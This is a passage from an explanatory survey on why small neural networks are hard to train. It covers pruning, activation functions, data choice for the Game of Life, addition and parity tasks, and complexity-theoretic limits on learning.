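These networks have few hidden units but more weights than training examples. The formula would require 114 hidden units for the 512 patterns of nine cells in the Game of Life, compared with two filters in the hand-built network. The theory also excludes ReLU and assumes that the inputs vary continuously, so it doesn't explain how to train a minimal Game of Life network.

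### Shrinking a large network

Another way to get a good small network is to train a large one and then shrink it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared this with training the small network from random weights. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, pruned about half of it, and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They also trained networks with the same pruned designs from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives the average accuracy on eight tests for some of their pruning methods.

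| Parts removed (method) | Pruned model | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron-width) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Channels (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Pruned models did clearly better than models started from random weights when both had the same 50 billion tokens. With all 250 billion, the models started from random weights mostly caught up. Xu and colleagues conclude that only methods that remove individual weights keep their advantage, but their figures don't fully support this. FLAP, which removes larger parts, also stayed ahead, and one of the methods that remove individual weights fell slightly behind on accuracy.

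If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training and then pruning the large model took about 1.6 times as much computation as the longer run from random weights, even though both used the same number of tokens. The advantage of pruning also shrank as more of the model was removed and had nearly vanished when 81% was removed, so pruning looks less promising as a way to reach a minimal network.

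*Distillation* trains a small student network to match the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to every possible answer, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues tested it on language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if the student's training budget was limited and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough data or computation, ordinary training did at least as well. A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could no longer match it closely.

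In these language models, a large network mostly saves training time. The experiments don't show whether it could also lead to exact solutions that training from random weights almost never finds, because nobody has a hand-built solution for predicting text.

### Changing the activation function

Ahmed and Davis kept the Game of Life network at its minimal size and changed its activation function, which acts on both filters and on the unit that combines them. They made 16 training runs with each of ten functions. These are the results for the eight functions with a fixed shape:

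| Activation function | Shape | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | z times the logistic function of z; dips below zero, then rises | 15 of 16 |
| Square | z²; falls, then rises | 15 of 16 |
| Root-square | √(z²), the size of z without its sign; falls, then rises | 8 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU | Always rises, but only slightly below zero | 4 of 16 |
| CELU | Always rises, but levels off below zero | 1 of 16 |
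| ReLU | Flat, then rises | 0 of 16 |
| Logistic (sigmoid) | S-shaped, always rises | 0 of 16 |
| Tanh | S-shaped, always rises | 0 of 16 |

The other two functions had adjustable shapes. One was a quadratic with three learned coefficients. The other, PReLU, is a leaky ReLU with a learned slope below zero, which can become negative and make the function V-shaped. Ahmed and Davis tested these two in 128 further runs for each setting:

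| What training could change | Quadratic | PReLU |
|---|---|---|
| All weights and the activation function | 128 of 128 | 124 of 128 |
| Filters and the activation function only | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
| Weights only | 78% | 59% |

A function that both falls and rises suits the Game of Life because a single unit can then pick out the middle range of neighbour counts. For a cell in state c with N live neighbours, let

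s = N + c/2

The cell is alive at the next step exactly when s is 2.5, 3 or 3.5. The nearest values that lead to a dead cell are 2 and 4. A single squaring unit can therefore separate the two cases by computing (s − 3)², which is at most 0.25 for a live result and at least 1 for a dead one. An activation function that never decreases needs a second filter to do this, as in the hand-built ReLU network.

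This also means that the squaring network is not minimal, because it needs only one of its two filters. The same is true with SiLU or root-square. In Ahmed and Davis's comparison, the networks all have the same number of weights, but some have a spare filter.

The spare filter probably doesn't explain their success on its own. ReLU networks with m = 2 have twice the filters they need, plus a spare combining unit, but their best result across a range of board densities was 5 of 16. The 59% for PReLU with its slope fixed at 0.25 for negative inputs is also hard to explain this way. This function always increases, so the network needs both filters, yet it succeeded far more often than ReLU.

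The lottery account is therefore incomplete, because the number of subnetworks can't explain why training succeeds from nearly all starting weights with one activation function and from almost none with another. The starting weights may still determine which runs succeed.

### Why tanh failed in one study and worked in another

In Bibin and Dereventsov's experiments, tanh networks learned the one-step game in 89 of 100 runs with Adam and random boards. At that success rate, Ahmed and Davis's sixteen failures in a row would be practically impossible, so differences between the experiments must explain them.

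| | Bibin and Dereventsov | Ahmed and Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Activation after the filters | Tanh | Tanh |
| Activation after the combining unit | ReLU | Tanh |
| Final sigmoid unit | No | Yes |
| Parameters | 23 | 25 |
| Learning rate | 0.03, the best of seven | 0.001 |
| Size of boards | 64 by 64 | 32 by 32 |
| Live cells at the start | 38% | 50% |

Bibin and Dereventsov also minimized mean squared error and trained every network for 10,000 epochs, whereas Ahmed and Davis stopped successful runs early. Neither pair changed these conditions one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

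The learning rate is a plausible explanation. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so moving it by 1 takes at least about 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 but only about 33 at 0.03. The second tanh is another possible explanation, because its slope becomes very small when the combining unit's total input is far from zero.

The learning rate can't explain all of the difference between the two studies, though. Both trained ReLU networks at a learning rate of 0.001, but 24 of 100 runs succeeded in one study and 0 of 16 in the other. If the true success rate were 24%, the chance of 16 failures in a row would be about 1%.

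Bibin and Dereventsov's hand-built tanh solution shows how two functions that always rise can together produce one that rises and then falls. The combining unit's total is

2 · tanh(N + 0.6c − 2.4) − 2 · tanh(N + 0.4c − 3.6) − 1

For a dead cell with one to five live neighbours, this gives −0.79, 0.08, 1.15, 0.08 and −0.79. After ReLU and rounding, the cell becomes live only if it has three live neighbours. Training often solved the task with this design, although it has no spare filter and its activation functions never decrease. An activation function that falls and rises therefore makes the solution simpler but isn't necessary for reliable training.

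### The same function, but slower training

The pattern of connections matters too. For example, adding a linear skip connection removes some of the traps in teacher-student problems. Connections can also change how long training takes even when there are no traps, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed with a problem that a single layer of linear units can solve.

The input is the height of a curve at n evenly spaced points. The curve consists of straight pieces, and the network has to report where it bends and by how much. If f(i) is the height at point i, the bend there is

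f(i − 1) − 2 · f(i) + f(i + 1)

which is zero along a straight piece. A fully connected layer can compute this for every point with n² weights, most of them zero. A convolutional layer needs only the three weights 1, −2 and 1. Both designs can represent the exact answer, and in both cases the loss is bowl-shaped.

Training time depends on the *condition number*, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. For example, the loss (100*a*² + *b*²)/2 has a condition number of 100. A learning rate above 0.02 makes *a* grow without limit. At 0.01, *a* reaches zero in one step, but *b* shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

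Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the condition number of the fully connected layer grows at least as fast as n^3.5, where n is the number of points. The convolutional layer's condition number grows as n^3. Ignoring constant factors, with 100 points the condition number is at least ten million for the fully connected layer and one million for the convolutional layer.

The convolutional layer still trains slowly because its three inputs are neighbouring heights on a curve, which are nearly equal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each group of three heights by a 3-by-3 matrix, calculated from the average products of the heights. The transformed inputs are uncorrelated and have the same average square, which brings the condition number close to 1, so the number of training steps no longer depends on n. The same correction for the fully connected layer would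 require a matrix with a row and column for every point, which is much harder to estimate and invert.

A larger network with several ReLU layers, trained to compress the curve and reconstruct it, still missed fine details at the bends after 50,000 steps. The extra capacity didn't help, but sharing three weights and rescaling the inputs did.

Poor conditioning of the inputs probably doesn't explain the Game of Life failures. For a linear unit with a bias and nine independent input cells, each alive with probability 0.38, the condition number of the squared error is only about 25. The curvature could be much more uneven once the later layers are included, but nobody appears to have measured it for the minimal network.

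## How the choice of training examples changes the odds

Correct weights give the right answer on every input, so they remain correct whichever inputs make up the training set. The choice of examples does, however, change the path that training takes from a random start, because gradient descent follows an average:

slope = sum over all kinds of example of (share of that kind in the data) × (average slope for that kind)

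Each training step follows the gradient averaged over the examples, so the direction depends on how common each kind of example is. In the Game of Life, examples could be grouped into 18 kinds by a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. Boards with more live cells give more weight to cells with many live neighbours, which moves the same starting weights in a different direction. Unlimited data would make the average exact, but it would still depend on the proportion of each kind.

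Some ways of choosing examples require knowing the rule being learned, and others don't. Anyone can try different densities of live cells without knowing Conway's rule, but labelling the intermediate steps of a parity requires knowing which bits are relevant, and a person who knows that could set the weights by hand. Success with such labels is therefore weaker evidence of what training can discover.

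### How full to make the boards

In the main experiment of *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, 3 of 64 minimal networks succeeded. Each board's density, the share of cells alive at the start, was chosen at random between 0 and 1. Very empty and very full boards are almost entirely dead one step later. Averaged over all densities, about 16% of cells are alive after one step, so a network that always predicts "dead" is right about 84% of the time.

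Springer and Kenyon then trained each network on boards of a single density, and tried many densities. At a density of 0.35, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about twice the rate at 0.40 and three times the rate at 0.30. They suspected that the best density is the one that leaves the most cells alive after one step, which they estimated to be about 0.38.

That density can be calculated. On a large board where each cell is alive with probability d, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. There are 56 ways to choose the three, so the probability that a cell starts dead and comes to life is

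(1 − d) × 56d³(1 − d)⁵

A live cell survives with two or three live neighbours, and there are 28 ways to choose two. The probability that a cell starts alive and survives is

d × [ 28d²(1 − d)⁶ + 56d³(1 − d)⁵ ]

The sum of the two simplifies to

P(alive after one step) = 28d³(1 − d)⁵(3 − d)

The fraction of cells alive after one step peaks at 37%, when d ≈ 0.364. This value of d comes from setting the slope to zero, which gives 9d² − 28d + 9 = 0.

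The difference from 0.38 comes from the edges. Springer and Kenyon's boards are 32 by 32 cells, and every cell outside them is always dead. Of the 1,024 cells, 120 have only five neighbours on the board and four have only three. These cells need a higher density to get enough live neighbours, and including them moves the peak to about 0.379.

The estimate is therefore right for these boards, but it doesn't explain the success rates well. The middle column below is calculated for a 32-by-32 board surrounded by dead cells.

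| Density at the start | Alive after one step | Successful minimal networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 32.8% | about 5% |
| 0.35 | 36.0% | 14% |
| 0.40 | 36.2% | about 7% |

Between 0.35 and 0.40, the share of live cells hardly changes, yet the success rate halves. Springer and Kenyon's broader explanation is that each local pattern has to appear often enough for the average gradient to lead quickly to a solution. On sparse boards, for example, the gradient mostly pushes the network towards answering "dead". They didn't measure the gradients to test this.

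Chance may also have exaggerated the peak. If each density had 128 runs, as it did for the networks twice as wide, the Wilson interval for the rate is about 9% to 21% at 0.35 and 4% to 13% at 0.40. The peak is also the best of 35 noisy results, one for each density, so it is likely to be partly luck. But the wider networks also did much better at 0.35 and 0.40 than at other densities, which suggests that the effect is real, though its size is uncertain.

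Ahmed and Davis repeated the experiment with 16 runs at each density, but too few minimal ReLU networks succeeded to confirm or refute the optimum. ReLU networks twice as wide did best at densities of 0.40 and 0.60, succeeding in 5 of 16 runs at each. At 0.60, only about 15% of cells are alive after one step, so that result doesn't fit the explanation, though 16 runs are too few to be strong evidence against it.

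The best density seems to depend on the network as well as on the game, because it changed with the activation function. SiLU networks did best at about 0.50. Networks with a learned quadratic function succeeded in all 16 runs at most densities, but in only 13 at 0.30.

### One designed board against fresh random ones

Bibin and Dereventsov filled a 32-by-32 board with patterns they considered important for learning the rule, then reflected it horizontally and vertically to make a symmetric 64-by-64 board. Each pattern therefore appears in four orientations, which should encourage the filters to treat all neighbours alike, as Conway's rule does. One group of networks trained only on this board, while the other trained on a new random board at every step, with 38% of cells alive on average.

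They compared the two with ten training algorithms and 100 runs for each combination. The table gives the average success rate over the ten algorithms. In the two-step networks, the two steps either share one set of 23 parameters or each have their own set of 23.

| Task and network | Activation after the filters | Random boards | Designed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ReLU | 15.5% | 20.8% |
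| One step | Tanh | 74.9% | 85.9% |
| Two steps, shared parameters | ReLU | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Two steps, shared parameters | Tanh | 22.0% | 55.7% |
| Two steps, separate parameters | ReLU | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Two steps, separate parameters | Tanh | 8.6% | 37.2% |

Training succeeded more often with the designed board in 52 of the 60 combinations of network and algorithm. The success rates were equal in six, mostly because no run succeeded with either kind of board. In the other two, both for the one-step tanh network, the designed board lowered the success rate from 92% to 69% with the algorithm Adafactor and from 89% to 82% with RMSprop.

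Training on the designed board was also sometimes slower. For the one-step tanh network, five of the ten algorithms took longer, and AdamW's reported time rose from 313 epochs to 8,992. Bibin and Dereventsov picked each learning rate for its success rate rather than its speed, which may explain some of the delay.

For the one-step ReLU network trained with Adam, using the designed board raised the number of successes only from 24 to 25. It helped much more with two steps. With shared parameters, the success rate rose from 8% to 25%, the same as for one step. Neither kind of training data includes the intermediate board, so omitting it need not lower the success rate if the examples are suitable. But even with the designed board, training never succeeded for three or more steps.

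The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the board's design from the effect of repetition. One group of networks trained on the same designed board thousands of times, while the others never trained on a board twice. Training on a single random board, repeated in the same way, would show how much the design's patterns and symmetry contributed, but Bibin and Dereventsov don't report such a test.

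### Showing the rare carries

Random sums seldom contain long carries, the hardest cases in addition. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 start a carry, ten pass one on and 45 absorb it. A carry that starts in a given column therefore runs through at least the next L columns with probability

0.45 × 0.1^L

In a ten-digit sum, 10 − L columns have at least L columns to their left. The table gives the average number of such chains in a million random sums.

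| Columns the carry runs through | Chains per million sums |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 405,000 |
| 2 or more | 36,000 |
| 3 or more | 3,150 |
| 5 or more | 23 |
| 7 or more | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.0005 |

A network can do well on random sums by using a shortcut that predicts a carry from a column only if the column's own two digits add up to ten or more. The shortcut fails only when the digits add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the previous column. This happens in about 5% of columns, and only those columns can train the network to go beyond the shortcut.

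For the small adders described earlier, Zarechnev raised the share of carry-heavy sums at the start of training from 30% to 80%. An earlier recipe had removed these sums once the network predicted more than 90% of tokens correctly. When the share was high, this caused a loop in which accuracy rose, the carry-heavy sums disappeared, accuracy fell and the sums came back. The new recipe phased them out on a fixed schedule, between steps 10,000 and 80,000 for the 74-parameter network. Training also began with small numbers and moved on to larger ones.

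These two recipes produced the success rates given earlier, about one seed in ten before the change and three out of three after it. If the old rate comes from one success in exactly ten runs, and the two recipes were equally good, three of the four successes would fall in the three new runs by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

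It is also unclear which change caused it, because the share of carries and the way they were phased out changed together, and the network also went from 75 parameters to 74. Choosing the sums requires knowing that long carries are difficult, but it doesn't require knowing how a transformer could compute them.

### Parity with unevenly distributed bits

Training on uniformly random strings gives very little information about which bits a parity depends on, because the label isn't correlated with any single bit. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) showed that this changes if the bits are more often +1 than −1.

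Let each bit have average value μ, independently of the others, and let the label be the product of k relevant bits. The label then averages μ^k. Multiplying it by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves k − 1 others, so the product averages μ^(k−1). The covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, is

relevant bit: μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

irrelevant bit: 0

With uniform strings, μ is zero, so the covariance for every bit is also zero when k is at least 2. With 20 relevant bits that are each −1 one time in 40, μ is 0.95 and the covariance for a relevant bit is about 0.037, which is easy to detect. In about 91% of these strings, at most one relevant bit is −1. A label of −1 therefore usually means that exactly one relevant bit is −1, so training can detect the relevant bits almost one at a time.

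Cornacchia and Mossel trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units on this task, with 100 input bits. They used the uneven strings until the loss was low, then switched to uniform ones. The network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs, whereas training on uniform strings alone had made no progress after 25,000. The network stayed at chance on uniform strings throughout the uneven phase, and its error on them fell quickly only after the switch.

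Both phases are necessary. The uneven strings contain two or three −1s on average, while uniform strings contain about 50. A network can fit the uneven strings perfectly and still have the wrong rule for uniform ones, much as a network trained on short strings can fail on long ones. Making the strings too uneven also slows training. With 10 relevant bits, training took more than 100,000 steps when only one bit in a thousand was −1, because most strings were then identical.

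Cornacchia and Mossel prove that the method can train even a close-to-minimal ReLU network, with about as many hidden units as relevant bits (up to logarithmic factors), in polynomial time. The proof uses specially chosen starting weights, an uncommon loss and separate training of each layer, so it doesn't give a success rate for ordinary random starts.

This method doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant, but it does require correct labels for strings that the trainer chooses. It also relies on the same rule applying to all strings. For any fixed number of training phases, Cornacchia and Mossel construct a task on which the method fails. The label is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are +1 and of a different set when many are, so the early strings can lead the network to the wrong bits.

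*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as part of a general pattern in which a well-chosen mismatch between training and test inputs can make learning easier, although researchers usually regard a mismatch as a problem. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that some classes of Boolean functions can be learned when the training inputs come from a different distribution than the test inputs, but not when the two distributions are the same.

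### The same strings in a different order

Often the data already exist, and the trainer can only choose their order. Training on easier examples first is called *curriculum learning*. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) tested it on a mixture of uniformly random strings and a small share of "sparse" ones, which are mostly +1. Some networks trained on the mixture throughout. Others trained first on the sparse strings, which can be separated out just by counting the −1s, and then on the whole mixture.

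The order of the training strings matters because the gradient is averaged over each batch. If 1% of the strings are sparse, a batch of 64 contains fewer than one of them on average, and the uniform strings dilute any sparse string's contribution to the gradient. Training on the sparse strings first avoids this dilution.

The task had five relevant bits out of 100, and the networks were large, with four hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units. The sparse strings contained one −1 on average. When few strings were sparse, ordinary training needed about a million examples, no fewer than with uniform strings alone. Of the mixtures tested, ordering the examples saved the most when 1% of the strings were sparse. As sparse strings became rarer, the number of training steps rose without ordering but stayed the same with it.

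When half the strings were sparse, ordinary training got a strong signal, and ordering the strings made training slower. Ordering also hardly helped with a target that added a two-bit parity to a six-bit one. Ordering seems to help mainly with the part of a target that depends on the fewest bits.

There is also a proof that ordering the examples can reduce the number of training steps when six or more bits are relevant and sparse strings are very rare. The claim that training without ordering must be slower applies to gradient descent with added noise, as do earlier results on parity. No proof yet covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

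### Fewer strings, repeated more often

Paren (2026) found in *Sometimes less is more* that a transformer may learn parity better from fewer distinct examples. In one experiment, the parity depended on nine of 18 bits, and the transformer trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 strings. Only the number of distinct strings varied.

| Different strings | Average times each was shown | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
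|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| New strings every time | 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network memorized a training set of 2,400 strings without learning the parity rule, and it couldn't fit even the training strings in the time allowed when there were 80,000 of them. It learned the rule perfectly from those 80,000 strings when given ten times as many steps, so the larger set only slowed training.

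For a fully connected network, by contrast, raising the number of strings from 8,000 to 80,000 under the same limit of 10,000 steps increased the longest string it could reliably handle from 16 bits to 22.

Paren also tried training the transformer on a tenth of the 80,000 strings before switching to the full set. This worked best when the first 90% of the steps used the small set. The method doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant or being able to rank the strings by difficulty.

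Nobody yet knows why repetition helps. Paren suggests that the useful part of the gradient is weaker relative to the noise when the strings are more varied, but hasn't measured this. Repetition might also explain part of the designed Game of Life board's advantage, although the networks trained on that board were convolutional and much smaller.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

A parity of many bits becomes easy to learn if training also supplies the intermediate results. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer this way on the parity of 12 relevant bits among 25. There are about 5.2 million possible sets of 12 bits. Each example included 11 hints as extra inputs: the first relevant bit, the parity of the first two, the parity of the first three, and so on up to the first 11.

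With all the hints present, the answer is the XOR of the last hint and the one relevant bit it leaves out, so the network only has to find two inputs. The researchers then set the last hint to zero. The answer is now the XOR of the previous hint and two relevant bits, one of which the network already uses. Each further stage adds one bit, until no hints remain and the network computes the whole parity.

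Training in stages with hints succeeded even though 10% of the labels were wrong, while training without hints failed. Mixing examples from all the stages in no particular order also worked, so the gain doesn't depend on a strict sequence, as long as some of the examples include hints.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that a simple sequence model can learn the parity of half the bits in a polynomial number of updates if it gets intermediate labels, but needs exponentially many without them. In experiments with transformers, *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that about 200 examples were enough when training either removed hints gradually or moved from shorter to longer chains of steps, compared with about a million without such an ordering.

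*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) breaks parity into two-bit steps arranged in a tree, much like Nye and Saxe's hand-built tree of XOR gates. A one-layer transformer that writes out the intermediate results provably learns the steps one level at a time, so the number of updates it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of relevant bits. Nye and Saxe trained their networks with labels for only the final answer, not for the output of each gate.

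Hints can have a drawback, however. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to keep a running total that returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, as a clock does. Transformers that wrote out every intermediate total did well even when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the training inputs. After the researchers removed the intermediate totals from training, many of the transformers still gave correct answers on familiar inputs but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

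All these methods require someone to compute the intermediate results, which for parity means knowing the relevant bits. With uneven strings, sparse-first ordering or repetition, the network has to find those bits itself.

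## Whether the fault lies with gradient descent or with the problem

Well-chosen examples can help gradient descent learn a parity, but other algorithms learn it quickly without them. When training fails to find a solution, a different algorithm might find it easily, or the problem might be hard for every algorithm. The experiments described so far don't distinguish these cases, because nearly all of them used some form of gradient descent.

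### Solving parity as a set of equations

Write each bit as 0 or 1. A parity is then the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 2. For three bits, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for a relevant bit and 0 for an irrelevant one. Every labelled string gives one equation:

| String | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
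| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the top equation to the bottom one cancels s₁ and s₂, because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, and leaves s₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the top one gives s₁ = 1, so the relevant bits are the first and the third. This method is Gaussian elimination, and it needed only three examples.

Elimination combines individual examples exactly, so it avoids the averaging that makes parity hard for gradient descent.

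Elimination also scales well. With n bits and m random examples, the chance that at least one wrong set of bits fits every example is less than 2^(n−m). For 50 bits, 60 examples are therefore enough to determine the right set more than 99.9% of the time, and elimination finds it in roughly 150,000 single-bit operations.

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained a network on pictures of random black-and-white 13-by-13 grids, each labeled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. It learned its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would need only about 180 pictures to find this parity rule for the 169 squares.

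Elimination has an advantage in this comparison because it assumes that the label is a parity, while the network has to discover this. But a single wrong label can make elimination give the wrong answer. If the label of 111 in the example were recorded as 1, the same steps would pick out the second bit alone. With 10% of labels wrong, a random batch of 50 examples is all correct about 0.5% of the time, so a program could keep trying new batches. For 500 bits, it would need batches of about 500, and the chance falls to about 10⁻²³, so retrying is impractical. Abbe and Sandon note that wrong labels can make parity hard for any algorithm, but when the labels are all correct, the difficulty clearly comes from gradient training.

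### Gradient descent that imitates other algorithms

Even this conclusion depends on the starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if the network and its starting weights are specially designed, stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that some algorithm can learn from examples with a running time and number of examples that grow only polynomially with the size of the input. The trained network is nearly as accurate as that algorithm, and its starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned.

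The proof constructs a network that works as a computer. Some of its parts carry out fixed logical operations, and Abbe and Sandon arrange them so that gradient steps do not change them. Other weights serve as memory. A gradient step on one example changes chosen memory weights by a controlled amount, which stores the example for later use. If the network predicts an example's label correctly, there is no gradient and the example is not stored. The general construction solves this with random bits, while for parity the examples with label 1 are enough. The network can then carry out a procedure such as elimination, although every change to its weights is an ordinary gradient step.

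The construction depends on information from individual examples. Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent on the exact average loss, with a tiny amount of random noise, can't learn a random parity of many bits from any starting point unless it takes exponentially many steps or uses extreme settings.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out where the change occurs. Suppose each step averages the gradients of b examples, with every entry limited to the range from −1 to 1, and rounds the average to a multiple of ρ. Gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if

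b × ρ < 1/8

For a batch of 64, the rounding precision ρ has to be smaller than 1/512. One example contributes at most 1/64 to the batch average, and coarser rounding could hide that contribution. If the batch size b is much larger than log n / ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner, so the earlier bound on such learners applies. Its power between these limits is unknown.

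None of this helps with ordinary random starts. Random weights don't form a functioning memory with logic around it, and the designed network is much larger than one that only computes the answer. Abbe and Sandon also show that enough random noise in the starting weights and the updates stops stochastic gradient descent from learning parities, if the learning rate is small and the gradients don't change too sharply. They conjecture that random starts fail whenever randomly initialized networks have almost no correlation with the target, even without added noise.

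Abbe and Sandon believe that natural tasks are usually different. For example, the objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network's output is probably somewhat correlated with that pixel's colour, so training can start to make progress.

### Fitting three units is hard for every algorithm

Other training problems are probably hard for all algorithms. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* considers a network with n input bits, two hidden units and one output unit. Each of these three units outputs +1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The paper proves that deciding whether any weights fit every example in a given labelled list is NP-complete.

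Blum and Rivest proved that this question is *NP-complete*. Proposed solutions to such a problem are quick to check, but a fast method for finding solutions would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The proof translates Set-Splitting, a problem known to be NP-complete, into training examples. In Set-Splitting, the solver is given a collection of items and some groups of them, and has to divide the items into two parts so that no group lies entirely in one part. For example, if the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution is to put items 1 and 3 in one part and item 2 in the other.

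Blum and Rivest represent each item by a string with a single 1, labeled negative, and each group by a string with a 1 for every member, labeled positive. They also label the all-zero string positive. A solution to the puzzle then gives weights for the two hidden units, each of which switches on when its weighted input exceeds −1/2. The output is positive only if both units are on.

| String | Total of unit 1: −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | Total of unit 2: 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | Output | Label |
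|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| 100 | −1 | 3 | − | − |
| 010 | 3 | −1 | − | − |
| 001 | −1 | 3 | − | − |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | + | + |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | + | + |

Conversely, any weights that fit the examples solve the puzzle. Each item's string has to switch off at least one hidden unit, and the items that switch off unit 1 can form one part of the split. If every member of a group switched off the same unit, each member's weight would be at or below the unit's negative threshold, and the group's total would be lower still. The unit would then be off for the group's string too, which contradicts the positive label. Six further examples on three extra inputs rule out fits in which the output unit combines the hidden units in some other way.

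This hardness applies even when the network can represent the examples. An algorithm that quickly found correct weights whenever they existed could also determine whether the puzzle has a solution, because one could run it for its allotted time and check whether its weights fit the examples. Replacing gradient descent with another algorithm therefore can't solve the problem in general.

But the theorem is about the worst case. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, each training algorithm is slow on some sets of examples as the number of inputs grows. The theorem doesn't imply that XOR, addition or the Game of Life produces such examples. Ten gradient-based algorithms usually failed on the minimal ReLU network for the Game of Life, but the game has one fixed rule, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a better algorithm would fail too. As Furman and colleagues point out, neural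 networks learn many practical tasks well, so those tasks must have some property that the worst cases lack.

### How a larger network can remove the hardness

Blum and Rivest also studied a version in which the output unit computes the XOR of the two hidden units. Fitting this network is NP-complete if each input can take three values. Yet a single threshold unit can fit the same examples easily if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs.

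Let u and v be the totals of the two hidden units after subtracting their thresholds. The XOR of the units depends only on whether u and v have the same sign, and so on the sign of u × v. Multiplying out u × v gives a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products, plus a constant. One unit can compute that sum if it receives the products as extra inputs, and linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear inequalities, finds suitable weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, this unit has 5,151 adjustable numbers, compared with 202 in the original hidden units.

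The difficulty came from requiring the answer to have the form of a particular small network. Linear programming finds weights that fit the examples, but they may not correspond to any pair of hidden units, so they don't solve the original problem. Extra width can also make fitting easy in a less useful way, since a network with one hidden unit for every positive example can memorize the training set without learning anything about new inputs.

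Cryptography provides tasks on which a larger network doesn't help. A network can compute a cipher-like function with a secret key stored in its weights. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips. A learner that predicted new outputs from examples could distinguish them, and so would break the cipher, whatever the size or design of its own network.

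Functions like this exist if *one-way functions* do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. Abbe, Kamath and their co-authors note that, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn everything that polynomial-size networks can compute. The imitation theorem does not remove this limit, because there is no efficient learner for gradient descent to imitate.

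This hardness applies to typical keys, not only the worst ones. However, the target network has to be large enough to compute the cipher, so it doesn't follow that a network with two hidden units, or 25 parameters, is hard to learn.

### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

NP-completeness distinguishes polynomial time from anything slower, but doesn't determine how much slower. For finer estimates, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero.

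Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. This is still far from polynomial, and for 1,000 variables it comes to about 10¹⁶⁵ steps.

| Result | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical-query bound for sparse parity | Nothing unproved | Stands |
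| Noisy full gradient descent fails on random parities | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| No polynomial-time method fits every three-unit network | P is not equal to NP | Stands |
| No efficient algorithm learns all polynomial-size networks | One-way functions exist | Stands |
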